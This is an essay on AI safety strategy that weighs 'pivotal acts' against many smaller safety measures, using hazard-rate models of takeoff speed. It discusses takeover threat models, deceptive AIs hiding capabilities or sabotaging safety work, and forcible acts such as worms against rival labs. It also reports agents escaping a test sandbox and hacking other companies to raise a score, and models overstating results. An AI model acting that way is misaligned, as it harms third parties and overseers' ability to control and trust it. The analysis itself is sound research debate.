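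Soares developed this point in his notes on the conversation. A plan that succeeds in a complicated world has to include ways of getting back on course when something interferes, and developers who try to shut the AI down or change its goal are also interfering. They need the AI's plan to overcome every obstacle except their own interference, and training is unlikely to produce that exception unless someone works out how to make it do so.

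Ngo thought the balance might still be favourable in the first AIs to surpass people. He suggested that training could perhaps produce one that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating whoever would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI is designing microscopic machines, 1% is enough to kill everyone. It has to spend so little time on the subject that it never finishes the thought. Yudkowsky did name a narrow AI that could design such machines as one of the more plausible miracles. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is harmless, and if designing microscopic machines were the same kind of problem, a successor might do it safely. But he expected the design work to require concepts that neither people nor AlphaFold had.

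Two of Ngo's suggestions were mainly political. AI could help monitor every potential AGI project, so that the United States and China could work on one together without each fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. Or it could produce arguments and demonstrations of the danger that would persuade key leaders to slow AI development. Yudkowsky answered that countries would not agree to monitoring strict enough to work, and that if they would, they could start without AI. He also thought an AI able to convince those leaders would be a superhuman manipulator, which is about the worst kind of AI to try to align.

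His reply about monitoring is weaker than his reply about machines. People's abilities change with their circumstances, so $H$ can rise. Ngo expected early AGI to create great wealth and many scientific advances, in a world that took the prospect of more powerful AI much more seriously. A monitoring agreement that was hopeless in 2021 might be possible in that world, and the AI might only need to make cheating easier to detect. Whether politics would have time to change is a separate question. Ngo said he was quite uncertain about the politics, and they left the subject there.

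He also complained that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default", because the optimist has to describe a complete way of saving the world years in advance, and when he can't, the discussion proceeds as if none exists. Yudkowsky answered that many people are optimistic only because they assume some less dangerous use of AGI will be enough, and that they should be able to say what it is. Both have a point, since someone who cannot name a weak act has no grounds for relying on one, but failing to name one doesn't show that none exists.

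### What the failed search shows

Yudkowsky goes further. In 2022 he wrote that nobody has named a weak pivotal act because there isn't one, and that this was not for want of people looking. How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let $p$ be the probability one gave to the existence of a weak act before anyone looked, and $q$ the probability that the search would have found it if it existed. After the search fails, the probability that one exists is

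$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

If someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the act exists, a failed search that had a 90% chance of finding it if it existed lowers that probability to 9%. A failed search that had only a 20% chance lowers it to 44%.

There are reasons to think $q$ was not very high. Few people had looked, and for years most researchers avoided the subject of pivotal acts, partly because it sounded alarming. Some ideas also never become public. Yudkowsky, for example, told Ngo that he had in mind an act that would be easier to align than melting GPUs, but he didn't say what it was because it too was far outside what people consider politically acceptable.

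The searchers could also easily have overlooked a use for AI because they had to guess what it would soon be able to do cheaply, and people are bad at this. Yudkowsky recalled that in 2014 a sensible person would have expected the next big surprise to be self-driving cars, but it was Go. Experts were still making such mistakes in 2026. Williams recounts that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, but it came that November.

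Yudkowsky also argues that $p$ should have been low from the start, which is a better argument than the failed search. A pivotal act has to stop everyone in the world from doing something many of them badly want to do, and it has to work against people about as clever as those attempting it. That takes a lot of power, and there is no particular reason to expect that a harmless machine could supply it. This argument is strong against acts that rely on force or secrecy, but weaker against an act most governments would welcome, because those governments would then supply much of the power.

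### What the mathematical AI of 2026 shows

Ngo predicted in 2021 that AI could do mathematics shallowly, as it had played Go. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go, and pointed out that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds of open problems at once. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) puts the number of manuscripts at 722. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, exactly six months after a language model first solved a fairly well-known open problem.

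That proof closely resembles the one in Yudkowsky's story about the aliens, since no person has to understand it. If the aliens had asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, this one would have earned humanity an aligned superintelligence. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, and called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

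The claim that no weak pivotal act exists still stands, since nobody has found a theorem whose proof would stop a rival AI developer. But one argument for the claim has become weaker. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AIs sufficiently superhuman at almost anything would be extremely liable to generalise to taking over the world, though he expected this to happen more slowly with theorem-proving. An AI has now done better than every human mathematician on a famous problem, and no catastrophe has followed. So $D$ is some way above $H$ in at least one difficult and valuable subject.

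It is hard to tell how far above, because Claude is a general model, not the shallow specialist that Yudkowsky described. Häggström reports that Alpöge obtained the proof by patiently prompting an unreleased version. In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that larger successors of GPT-3 would be writing correct science papers within a few years. He thought that by the time an AI could do so, it would probably have learned to think too deeply to be safe. If the models of 2026 are still shallow, then shallow thinking can achieve much more than he expected, and a weak pivotal act based on research is more plausible than it seemed. If they have learned to think deeply, they may be close to the dangerous level, and their good behaviour so far is poor evidence of how they would behave above it.

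Observers are divided along roughly these lines. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so that an AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky rejects one reassuring explanation, that AI is only solving famous problems that happen to be easy for it. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, he points out that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as the warning sign. Snider is glad that superhuman research came before broad independence but calls the order a coincidence, because the companies were also training their models for independence. If so, broad independence may follow soon.

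Mathematics also makes Ngo's favourite proposal look more feasible than it is. A proof checker can check an AI's proofs millions of times without error, but nobody has a program that can check as reliably whether a powerful AI is aligned. Some alignment research consists of theorems and experiments with definite results, and the new models should help with those. But many experiments in making AI more capable also have definite results, and if AI speeds up that work more than alignment research, the people looking for a safe pivotal act will have less time to find one.

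### Where time comes in

Only two of the six premises involve time. One is that rivals can soon build what the leader has built, which Yudkowsky said would take months to a couple of years. The other is that restraint only delays the disaster. The length of the delay depends on how fast hardware and software improve and how tightly governments control them.

The argument claims that developers get no second try, that a weak, safe AI leaves everyone else free to build a dangerous one, that people can't stop them without a powerful AI, and that an AI powerful enough to help is dangerous. These claims don't mention time, because they are about what an AI or a person can do, however long it took to reach that point.

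None of the six premises specifies how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. Yudkowsky did estimate a similar interval, telling Ngo that he mostly expected less than five years between an AGI with roughly, if weirdly, human ability and one that would destroy the world if someone ran it on more GPUs.

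## Where the speed of takeoff enters the argument

The speed of takeoff affects how well the alternatives to a pivotal act would work. Yudkowsky's premise that people can't stop every dangerous project without a powerful AI is partly a judgement about what safety research, inspections, laws and treaties can achieve. These all take time, and while they might achieve a lot in ten years, most would achieve nothing in ten weeks.

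In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, because aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in several ways without any one of them being decisive. A commenter discussing the reply found this a big clarification but thought it depended largely on whether takeoff is hard or soft. In a hard takeoff, the commenter argued, a measure has to be severe, because it must either keep everyone from deploying AGI or be strong enough to counter a superintelligence. So the sharper the takeoff, the more good outcomes depend on pivotal acts rather than incremental improvements. The commenter also asked whether any small steps could add up to a pivotal change in a hard takeoff.

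The commenter compared Christiano's approach to "escape velocity" in life extension, the idea that people could live indefinitely without anyone curing ageing all at once, as long as each treatment keeps them alive until the next one. Suppose a woman can expect to live ten more years. If medicine adds six months to her remaining life expectancy every year, it still falls by six months a year and reaches zero after twenty years. If medicine adds thirteen months every year, her remaining life expectancy grows, and she may live to receive treatments that nobody could have developed when she had ten years left.

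Safety measures might give researchers more time in the same way. A better test for deception could make AI safe enough for another year, during which researchers could find a better training method. But the same treatments only postpone death if progress stays below escape velocity. The comparison is also too optimistic in one respect, because people age at a fairly steady pace, while AI development can accelerate.

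### An illustrative model

A simple model makes the claim more precise. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has yet happened. Suppose it starts at $h$ per year and safety measures halve it every $T$ years. After $t$ years it is $h \cdot 2^{-t/T}$. The total over all future time is $hT/\ln 2$, so the chance of never having a catastrophe is

$$P(\text{survival}) = e^{-hT/\ln 2}$$

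The values in the table are illustrations, not estimates of the real danger.

| Starting hazard per year | Time for the hazard to halve | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 year | 87% |
| 0.1 | 5 years | 49% |
| 3 | 1 year | 1% |
| 3 | 3 months | 34% |
| 3 | 12 days | 87% |

If the hazard starts at 0.1 and each year's work halves it, humanity probably survives without a pivotal act, because the hazard falls quickly enough to keep the total risk small.

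A hazard is a rate, so unlike a probability it can exceed 1. If it stayed at 3 per year, the chance of catastrophe would be 22% within the first month and 95% within the first year. With measures that halve the hazard once a year, only 1% of such worlds survive. To bring survival back to 87%, the hazard would have to halve every 12 days.

At that pace, people would have to reduce the danger by a factor of 32 in two months and about a thousand in four months. Doing so would change humanity's prospects as drastically as Arbital's definition requires, however many steps it took. So small steps can add up to a pivotal change in a hard takeoff, but only if they come so fast that together they amount to one act.

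A faster takeoff could raise the hazard rate by fitting more dangerous events into each year. Suppose every new generation of AI adds 0.1 to the total hazard unless developers make it safer than the last. One generation a year gives a hazard rate of 0.1 per year, and thirty give a rate of 3. At the faster pace, an 87% chance of survival requires the hazard rate to halve every 12 days, which is also the time between generations. Humanity's chance of survival is therefore the same in both cases if developers halve the danger with each generation.

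On this view, the important quantity is how much safety work people can finish per generation. If AI does most of that work, it may speed up too, but other kinds of work won't. For example, a law that takes two years to pass arrives two generations late in the slower world and sixty generations late in the faster one.

### When some danger always remains

The model's assumption that the hazard can fall towards zero favours small measures. Some danger might remain that none of them can reduce, such as a secret project in a country that ignores every agreement. Suppose this adds a permanent hazard of 1% a year. Over a century, it multiplies the chance of survival by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, so 87% becomes 32%. After two centuries, the chance is 12%.

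Small measures therefore have to end the risk eventually, not just slow it down. This supports MIRI's insistence on ending the acute risk period. It's fair to demand that anyone who hopes to do without a pivotal act offer some account of how the last 1% goes away, as well as a list of useful policies.

They would have a long time to work on it, though. If people took twenty years to eliminate a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe in that time would be 18%. At a hazard of 3 per year, the chance is the same after 24 days. Something has to end the risk in both worlds, but in twenty years it could be a treaty, a new kind of chip that blocks unsafe programs, or a thorough understanding of how to align AI. In 24 days it has to be something people have already prepared, or that a very capable AI can prepare for them.

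### Danger against response

So far the starting hazard has been given and safety measures have only reduced it. In reality, AI progress would also be pushing it up. If progress alone would double the hazard every $D$ years, and safety measures alone would halve it every $T$ years, then after $t$ years it is

$$h \cdot 2^{\,t/D - t/T}$$

The hazard falls only if $T$ is less than $D$, the equivalent of escape velocity. Consider two cases with the same starting hazard of 0.1 and the same safety measures, which alone would halve the hazard every year. If progress alone would double it every two years, the combined effect is to halve it every two years, and the chance of survival is 75%. If progress alone would double it a little faster than every ten months, the hazard grows, and there is an even chance of catastrophe within about four and a half years.

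The same equation can show how the speed of a takeoff affects the chance of survival. Suppose that AI becomes eight times as dangerous during the takeoff and then stops getting more dangerous, while safety measures keep halving the hazard every year. The chance of survival is 76% if the rise takes six years and 35% if it takes three months. The difference comes entirely from speed, because the starting point, the total increase in danger and the quality of the safety work are the same in both cases.

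If the eightfold rise happens overnight, the chance of survival is 32%, hardly worse than with a three-month rise. An overnight rise could happen without a hard takeoff if a laboratory found the kind of missing idea described earlier. The commenter's "sharp" and "smooth" cover both speed and continuity, and either kind of takeoff can leave people with too little time. The important factor is how fast the danger grows relative to the response. A two-year takeoff counts as soft, but it could still be too fast for a treaty that takes five years.

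The response may itself depend on the takeoff, but the model keeps $T$ fixed. In the discussion of MIRI's *The Problem*, someone defending the text asked a critic whether its conclusion would change if people had three years to work with AGIs of nearly human ability before those became obviously superintelligent. The critic thought it would. Takeoff speed was partly why the critic rejected the idea that humanity's best or only remedy is to avoid building superintelligence for a long time. The critic expected that during those three years AI's importance would be much more obvious, and people could use the human-level systems to deal with the danger. In the model's terms, $T$ would get shorter when it mattered. The critic added that superintelligence would then arrive in a world less like today's, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

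Critch's argument in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) depends on the same kind of interval. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the first group to build a safe one should therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

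This plan needs enough time between the demonstration and the danger for outsiders to see the evidence, believe it and act on it. One of Critch's readers imagined a case without enough time. The first AGI improves itself explosively and tells its developers that it could gain total power in a millisecond but is waiting for their instructions. It also tells them that the second project is one day behind and has got alignment wrong. No regulator could do anything useful within a day. The case is extreme, and it isn't evidence of how likely such a short warning is, but it shows that Critch's alternative requires a minimum amount of warning.

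### Need and means

A hard takeoff makes a pivotal act more necessary and also gives one project the power to perform it. These effects are easy to confuse because the classic picture of a hard takeoff includes both. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the effect on power. In a fast takeoff, a clever and careful team that gets there first can do everything right without lobbying any government, so it makes sense to work out the technical details beforehand. The slower the takeoff, the more people should work on their ability to steer governments and companies.

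The faster AI improves, the more power a company gains from a given lead. If a company is three weeks ahead of its nearest rival and the power of both companies' AIs doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 4% more powerful than its rival's. If their power doubles every three days, the leader's AI is 128 times as powerful. Power isn't really a single number, but a 4% advantage clearly wouldn't let a company shut down its competitors against their will, and a 128-fold advantage might.

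Between these extremes, a takeoff can be fast enough to create the need for a pivotal act but too slow to give anyone the power to carry one out. If power doubles every month, AI becomes about 4,000 times as powerful in a year, which is probably too fast for legislation. But a company with a three-week lead would have AI only about 60% more powerful than the next company's. Small measures would be too slow, and nobody would be strong enough to act alone. The companies would have to stop together, or governments would have to stop them, and either would be difficult at such short notice. Anyone who expects a hard takeoff and concludes that the leading laboratory should prepare a pivotal act has to show that the takeoff will be fast enough, or the lead long enough, to avoid this situation.

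An actor can also be able to carry out a pivotal act without having much need for one. The state in the earlier example, whose control of chip factories kept it ten years ahead, might be able to stop every other project throughout a slow takeoff, but it would also have years to try inspections, agreements and shared safety methods first. The need could return if its lead began to shrink.

A soft takeoff with several close competitors may remove both the means of a forcible pivotal act and the need for one. One participant in the 2022 debates suggested steering towards a future in which no single AI can ever kill everyone, as is true today. No single AI could then destroy all the world's GPUs against the owners' wishes either, because people would have defences against most of the methods it might use. Losing the means of a forcible pivotal act would be a sign of success in that future, but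 it would be bad news if a soft takeoff removed the means while the danger continued to grow.

The need for an act also depends on how dangerous the act is. Let $f$ be the probability that an attempt ends in catastrophe, and suppose that a successful attempt ends all further risk. Then a group improves humanity's chances by trying only if

$$1 - f > P(\text{survival without the act})$$

If small measures give an 87% chance of survival, a pivotal act is worth attempting only if the attempt is less than 13% likely to end in catastrophe. If they give a 1% chance, it is worth attempting even at a 98% risk of catastrophe. This helps explain how Yudkowsky could accept an AGI with almost a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Someone who expects small measures to work would think this reckless, even if they agreed with him about every technical detail of the AGI.

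In this calculation, a pivotal act can be more or less necessary. In the world with an 87% chance of survival, a perfectly safe pivotal act would still be worth performing because it would remove the other 13% risk, but humanity could survive without it. It is much easier to show that a pivotal act would be valuable than to show that one is required.

Speed also affects how long developers can test their AI before acting. Suppose a group could carry out its act today with a 30% risk of catastrophe, or spend a month on further tests and reduce the risk to 20%. If the hazard rate for a catastrophe caused by somebody else is 3 per year, acting now gives a 70% chance of survival, while waiting gives about 62%. If that rate is only 0.1 per year, waiting raises the chance from 70% to about 79%. So a faster takeoff, represented here by the higher hazard rate, makes the act more urgent and also pushes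 developers to attempt it with a less trustworthy AI.

In a comment on Critch's post, Scott Alexander said this called for normal cost-benefit calculation, and wondered whether there was any reason to think that teams would be biased in making it. Critch had suggested one in the post. A team organised around a pivotal act would feel pressure to use a powerful technology quickly, before its competitors could shut it down or defend themselves. Such a team might overestimate the hazard outside its own laboratory, which would bias the calculation towards what the team already wanted to do.

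### Whether the power to stop rivals is evidence of speed

Alexander's main point was that a laboratory wouldn't have to decide any of this in advance. He agreed that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act isn't necessarily a good idea. But a group that found itself able to build an AI that could destroy all competing projects would have learned that AGI had arrived for it and that others were probably close behind. The AI's impressive abilities would suggest a fast takeoff, and existing regulation would evidently be too weak, since it hadn't stopped the group. Alexander thought that maybe the group should act in that unusual situation.

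If he is right, the need for a pivotal act and the ability to carry one out tend to arise together. A laboratory in a soft takeoff would rarely be tempted to carry out a pivotal act, because it would rarely be able to.

Another reader replied that destroying all competing projects might not take such an impressive AI. It could spend a month finding a few bugs in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and in TensorFlow, a machine learning library. It could then write something like Stuxnet, a computer worm that people wrote without help from AI and that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. The reader didn't think this sounded like a very fast takeoff.

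The disagreement is about how often a laboratory would have this power in a soft takeoff. Christiano started with a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. If half of all fast takeoffs would give the leading laboratory the power to destroy its rivals' projects, but only 5% of soft takeoffs would, a laboratory that discovers it has this power should raise its probability of a fast takeoff from 33% to 83%. If sabotage takes so few resources that the power is available in 40% of soft takeoffs, the probability rises only to 38%. Alexander's inference is therefore sound if the figure for soft takeoffs is near 5%, but almost worthless if it is near 40%.

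The reply is strongest when the act is a single attack, which isn't pivotal if everyone recovers from it. A worm might erase data and disable machines worldwide, but its victims would restore their backups, fix the bugs and probably disconnect their most important systems. Their governments would treat the attack as a hostile act and might build AI faster in response. Another participant made the same objection to destroying GPUs, arguing that the countries that lost them would rebuild the factories and carry on in a more combative world, unless the attacker could defeat all their armed forces.

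The value of a temporary delay also depends on the speed of takeoff. Suppose a worm sets every rival back three months. If the leader's AI doubles in power every year, it becomes about 19% more powerful in that time, and the leader is in much the same position as before, but with more enemies. If the AI doubles in power every three days and nothing slows it down, after thirty doublings it is about a billion times as powerful. The leader could then stop its rivals for good, provided it had kept every stronger version aligned. The same worm could therefore begin a pivotal act in a hard takeoff, but might not in a soft one.

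The reader also objected to the timing in Alexander's argument. A sensible group would probably have worked out what was happening long before it had the AI, because it would have watched the AI's abilities grow. It might have seen early versions find serious bugs, then write working attacks, then break into well-protected companies. In a soft takeoff this could go on for years, and other laboratories and governments would see much of it too. They could repair their software and guard their machines before anyone could disable them all.

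A laboratory would learn much more from finding that it could keep every rival stopped for years than from finding that it could disrupt them once, because the first power would be much rarer. But it would mainly learn that it had a very large lead. A company might get such a lead from a few weeks of explosive progress, and a state might get it by controlling the chip supply for a decade.

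## The case that many smaller measures are enough

An aligned AI can make the world safer without stopping anyone. Christiano argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that it could shorten the period of risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and taking up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively.

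In this debate, "free energy", a term borrowed from physics, means easy gains that nobody has taken yet, such as servers with known bugs, mispriced shares, and well-paid online work that few people can do. Suppose an unaligned AI escapes from a laboratory and needs money and computers. Today it might find thousands of badly protected machines. If aligned AIs had already repaired those machines and taken the online work, the escaped AI would have to compete with them for money and computers, so it would grow much more slowly even though it was just as clever and hostile.

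Christiano also points out that hopes for alignment can be "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several may be enough. If three independent hopes each have a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 78%. But the hopes may share a requirement. If none of them can work without several years of warning, and the chance of getting those years is 50%, the chance that at least one works falls to 39%.

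He agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI could well take control from humanity for good, and perhaps abruptly, and he is not especially optimistic about how people will respond. He expected no strong consensus about the danger until AI posed a meaningful existential risk every year, and thought the world might respond unproductively even then. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the COVID pandemic made him less confident. This is a problem for his proposal, because a demonstration of danger achieves little if it convinces people but they do nothing useful.

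### Gradual improvement and early usefulness

Christiano's case depends on AI getting better at research gradually. He expects AI to improve AI as people do, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. On this view, there is no threshold at which AI becomes able to improve itself, and weaker AIs will speed up AI research a little long before any AI can double its pace. By the time one can, he thinks, AI will also be able to accelerate alignment research greatly.

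In an online discussion that year, somebody asked him whether AI would have to help alignment more than it helped the development of dangerous systems. He didn't think so. It would be enough for AI to speed up both at the same rate. A small calculation shows why, and what the answer leaves out. Let $A$ be the researcher-years of alignment work still to do, and $C$ the researcher-years of other AI research that remain before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. If $a$ and $c$ researchers are doing the two kinds of work, and AI multiplies their speed by $k_A$ and $k_C$, alignment is ready in time if

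$$\frac{A}{a\,k_A} < \frac{C}{c\,k_C}$$

Suppose 100 people have 400 person-years of alignment work to do, while 400 people have 2,000 person-years of other research to do that leads to danger. Alignment takes four years and the danger arrives after five. If AI makes everyone ten times as fast, alignment still comes first, but the margin shrinks from a year to about five weeks. Any step that still moves at human speed, such as persuading a board of directors to adopt the new method, has to fit into those five weeks. If AI makes the alignment researchers only five times as fast and everyone else ten times as fast, the alignment researchers finish almost four months too late.

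Christiano also assumes that AI becomes useful for alignment before it becomes catastrophic. This nearly contradicts Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, but it requires less of an AI than a weak pivotal act would. An AI that saves researchers a fifth of their time is useful, even if it is far from able to end the acute risk period by itself.

One of Christiano's reasons is that training should weed out AIs that hide what they can do, because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things. Yudkowsky, by contrast, often imagines an AI that avoids impressive work while it waits for a chance to strike. Christiano argues that before anyone has an AI that can design microscopic machines, people will have seen other AIs do something slightly less impressive. Those weaker AIs will already have transformed human research, unless they have killed everyone by more mundane means.

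He also thinks that in almost every field of research, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, which would let people use ideas they couldn't have come up with themselves. How far this helps depends on how reliable the checks are. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, of which ten are good, and reviewers accept all the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. About sixty proposals would pass, and five out of six of those would be bad. A second, independent review of the same quality would leave twelve or thirteen, most of them good. But if the AI writes its bad proposals to fool reviewers, the second reviewer may well accept the same bad proposals as the first.

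Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first try that really matters, but he thinks they can learn from failures before then. Researchers can create small-scale examples of alignment failures, including models that behave well only to deceive their developers, and test remedies on them. He worries that nothing forces companies to do this, because they can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder scientifically.

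Christiano's proposal also needs aligned AI to be competitive. In the same discussion, he said he wanted it to run factories, write software and manage armies about as well as unaligned AI could, so that most people could hold their own against a smaller group that used unaligned AI freely. If safety made an AI half as capable, careful companies would lose business to careless ones, and much of the free energy would remain. Christiano believed the real source of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was Yudkowsky's deep doubt about competitive alignment.

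### Layers of defence or a turning point

Jan Kulveit makes a more general case for small measures. In the discussion under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, he compares AI safety to the safety of nuclear power plants. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, shooting everyone in it and shutting the reactor down properly, but engineers make plants safe by adding safeguards at many points, so that a failure at one point doesn't spread. Kulveit expects most of the safety of AI to come from similar layers of safeguards.

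Layered safeguards work best when they fail independently. Three independent safeguards that each stop 90% of failures let only one in a thousand through. But if all three share a weakness that lets 5% of failures through, adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help. Unlike water in a reactor, a capable, hostile AI would look for such a weakness.

Kulveit called the search for pivotal acts a "wrong-way reduction", which means replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. The tidy problem is appealing because it is easy and satisfying to brainstorm about something definite, such as tiny robots that destroy GPUs. He also thought that one artificial division leads to others. Someone who sorts AIs into strong ones, which can carry out a pivotal act, and weak ones, which can't, may go on to sort research the same way. They would then consider tools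 for seeing what happens inside an AI useful for weak systems and useless for strong ones, without asking how strong a system a somewhat better tool would work on.

Rob Bensinger answered that AGI destroys the world by default. People can act deliberately to prevent this, but he saw no smooth path from 2022 to a good future without some major deliberate actions. He thought humanity would die unless it used some new technology to keep AGI from spreading. He found Kulveit's rule about complex systems far too general, because it would give the same advice even in exceptional cases and because considering only a situation's complexity ignores almost everything else about it.

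Kulveit had challenged defenders of the concept to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. Bensinger didn't think a lack of examples would prove much, since AGI is new and needn't have small effects just because earlier technologies did. He also suspected that vague plans sound hopeful mainly because nobody has worked out what would happen at each step, while a definite plan looks harder because its difficulties are visible.

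Kulveit replied that Bensinger had conflated two claims. He found it highly implausible that no smooth path to safety exists, but plausible that such paths exist and humanity won't take one without deliberate effort. He thought some of the effort would come from incentives. As AIs become more powerful, developers may want alignment because an AI that does what its users intend is a better product. He did not think this would be enough by itself, but thought such forces could grow strong enough without any event that people would recognise at the time as the turning point.

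The distinction helps because a smooth path can still be deliberate, as when thousands of engineers made air travel safe over decades. Kulveit can accept Bensinger's claim if it is that safety won't happen by accident. Bensinger's stronger claim, that only a new technology can keep AGI from spreading, needs evidence about inspections, chips and governments, and neither man offered much in this exchange. Bensinger was still right to ask for the steps. Someone who relies on layers of safety measures should be able to say which failure each layer stops and what happens to the failures that all of them miss.

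### AI labour against AI danger

*AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025), an essay from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's series on how to solve the alignment problem, supplies some of those steps. He describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, more capable AIs help to build still more capable AIs. In the safety loop, people use AIs that are already safe to improve their defences, which lets them safely use somewhat more capable AIs to improve those defences further. He argues that survival depends on the safety loop outpacing or restraining the capability loop.

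Carlsmith describes three kinds of defence: the ability to make each new level of AI safe, to judge how dangerous the next level would be, and to hold back when necessary. AI could help with all three by designing and running alignment experiments, forecasting risks, looking for escaped AIs on the internet, or helping negotiators find an agreement that both sides can verify. He thinks the improvements can come from a very large number of people and machines, none of them doing anything dramatic. He calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts" and credits the point to Christiano.

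Carlsmith accepts that the world may need a drastic improvement, but not that it has to come from one action. He is also more doubtful than Christiano about free energy. He agrees that ordinary AIs competing in the economy would make it harder for a rogue AI to gain money and influence, but he doubts that this is where people working on safety can do the most good.

The plan works best in what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", where AIs are capable enough to radically improve the defences but can't yet overpower humanity. This resembles the gap between $P$ and $D$ that a weak pivotal act would need, but the lower limit may be below $P$, because the AI doesn't have to be capable of any single decisive act. People can also raise the upper limit with countermeasures such as better computer security, because an AI that could take over a badly defended world may be unable to take over a well-defended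 one.

Even a wide sweet spot may not last long. Suppose AI can double in power three times between becoming very useful and becoming able to overpower humanity. If each doubling takes six months, people have a year and a half to work with such AIs. If AI research accelerates until each doubling takes a month, they have three months. Carlsmith therefore suggests that if people can hold back only for a limited time, they may do best to hold back inside the sweet spot, when each month yields a great deal of AI labour. But he warns that companies that race ahead while promising to slow down at the last moment may not do so. Earlier restraint, he adds, could give everyone practice at holding back.

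Carlsmith takes the objections seriously. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad. Power-seeking AIs might sabotage safety work while doing other work well. An AI capable enough to help might already be capable enough to take over. Even without these problems, AI may be able to automate capability research well before it can automate alignment research, or companies may spend too little on safety. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know that the plan will work, but he argues that giving up on AI labour now would mean abandoning the most powerful tool available before seriously trying to use it.

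According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders held in early 2024 that people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of ability, and should enhance human intelligence first. That would take a long time, so governments would have to pause AI worldwide for many years, which Carlsmith thinks would be very hard to achieve. His own plan is difficult too, because it depends on an AI that people can trust with safety research before they fully understand alignment.

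One of Carlsmith's readers objected that companies have different limits on what they can build safely, so humanity can still die if one company's defences keep up with its AI but another's don't. Carlsmith replied that he had left out such complications for simplicity. The omission matters here because Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act is largely about what the less careful companies will do. The safety loop has to reach those companies too, through shared methods, laws or defences that protect everybody.

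### Alignment research by AI

When Carlsmith wrote, AIs were already doing many small jobs in alignment research. They graded other models' answers during training, labelled the components that researchers found inside networks, and watched models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. They also picked out the experiments in which a model had only pretended to be aligned. All of this speeds up research that people have designed. Carlsmith's hopes depend on AIs that also think of the ideas, criticise them, choose and run the experiments, and interpret the results. He thought this important enough to devote his next essay to it, *Can we safely automate alignment research*.

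The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are little evidence that AI can choose what to study or notice when a promising result is illusory. Epoch AI (2026) tested that kind of work in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The models achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain and overstated their results in their write-ups. The task was not alignment research, where exaggeration would do more harm. A company that overrates a training method soon finds out because its next model is disappointing, but a company that overrates a safety method may see nothing wrong with its next model until that model has a chance to do serious damage.

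Much work remains before developers can meet OpenAI's own standard for safety arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-backed arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI called such cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that nobody has studied before. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will respond to a broken pump, but nobody can yet do the same for a new model that finds an unexpected way to get its reward.

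So AI has made alignment researchers more productive, but no one has shown that it has done so by a larger factor than for their colleagues who build more capable models. In the earlier calculation, both $k_A$ and $k_C$ have risen.

### Demonstrations of danger

Christiano imagined people using aligned AI to show how dangerous unaligned AI could be, but the most influential demonstration of 2026 was an accident. On 21 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet, and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a leading advocate of faster AI development, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and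 that it had forced the company to pause training. He later said that people might have to pace AI development so that society had time to strengthen its defences.

A week after the announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 entries on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day and that the signatories included senior executives.

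The letter, most of which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that AI development may become too fast for people to understand or control the results. The signatories say competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow all frontier development together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. OpenAI endorsed the aim, saying AI progress might at some point be so fast that the world would need to pace it.

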